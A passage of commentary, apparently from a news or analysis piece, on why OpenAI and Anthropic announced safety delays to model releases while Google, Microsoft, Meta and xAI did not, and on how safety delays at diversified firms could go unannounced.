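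Meanwhile, these companies kept investing. Google was renting extra computers from SpaceX, and Microsoft still planned to follow each leading model within months, a plan that depends on other developers continuing to advance. Musk supported the essay, but xAI announced no delay.

The companies best able to afford a delay have therefore announced fewer delays than the labs. One explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to serious incidents involving their own models. They were also ahead, so they could slow down for a few weeks without falling far behind, whereas Meta had only just caught up. Both labs were also preparing to go public while regulators watched closely, which gave them a commercial reason to look careful.

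Diversified companies may also have delayed models for safety reasons without saying so. Alphabet doesn't have to explain why a Gemini model is late, and its investors are usually more interested in advertising and cloud revenue. A safety delay at Google could look like an ordinary engineering problem from outside. Public announcements are therefore better evidence of safety delays at the labs than of a lack of them at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.
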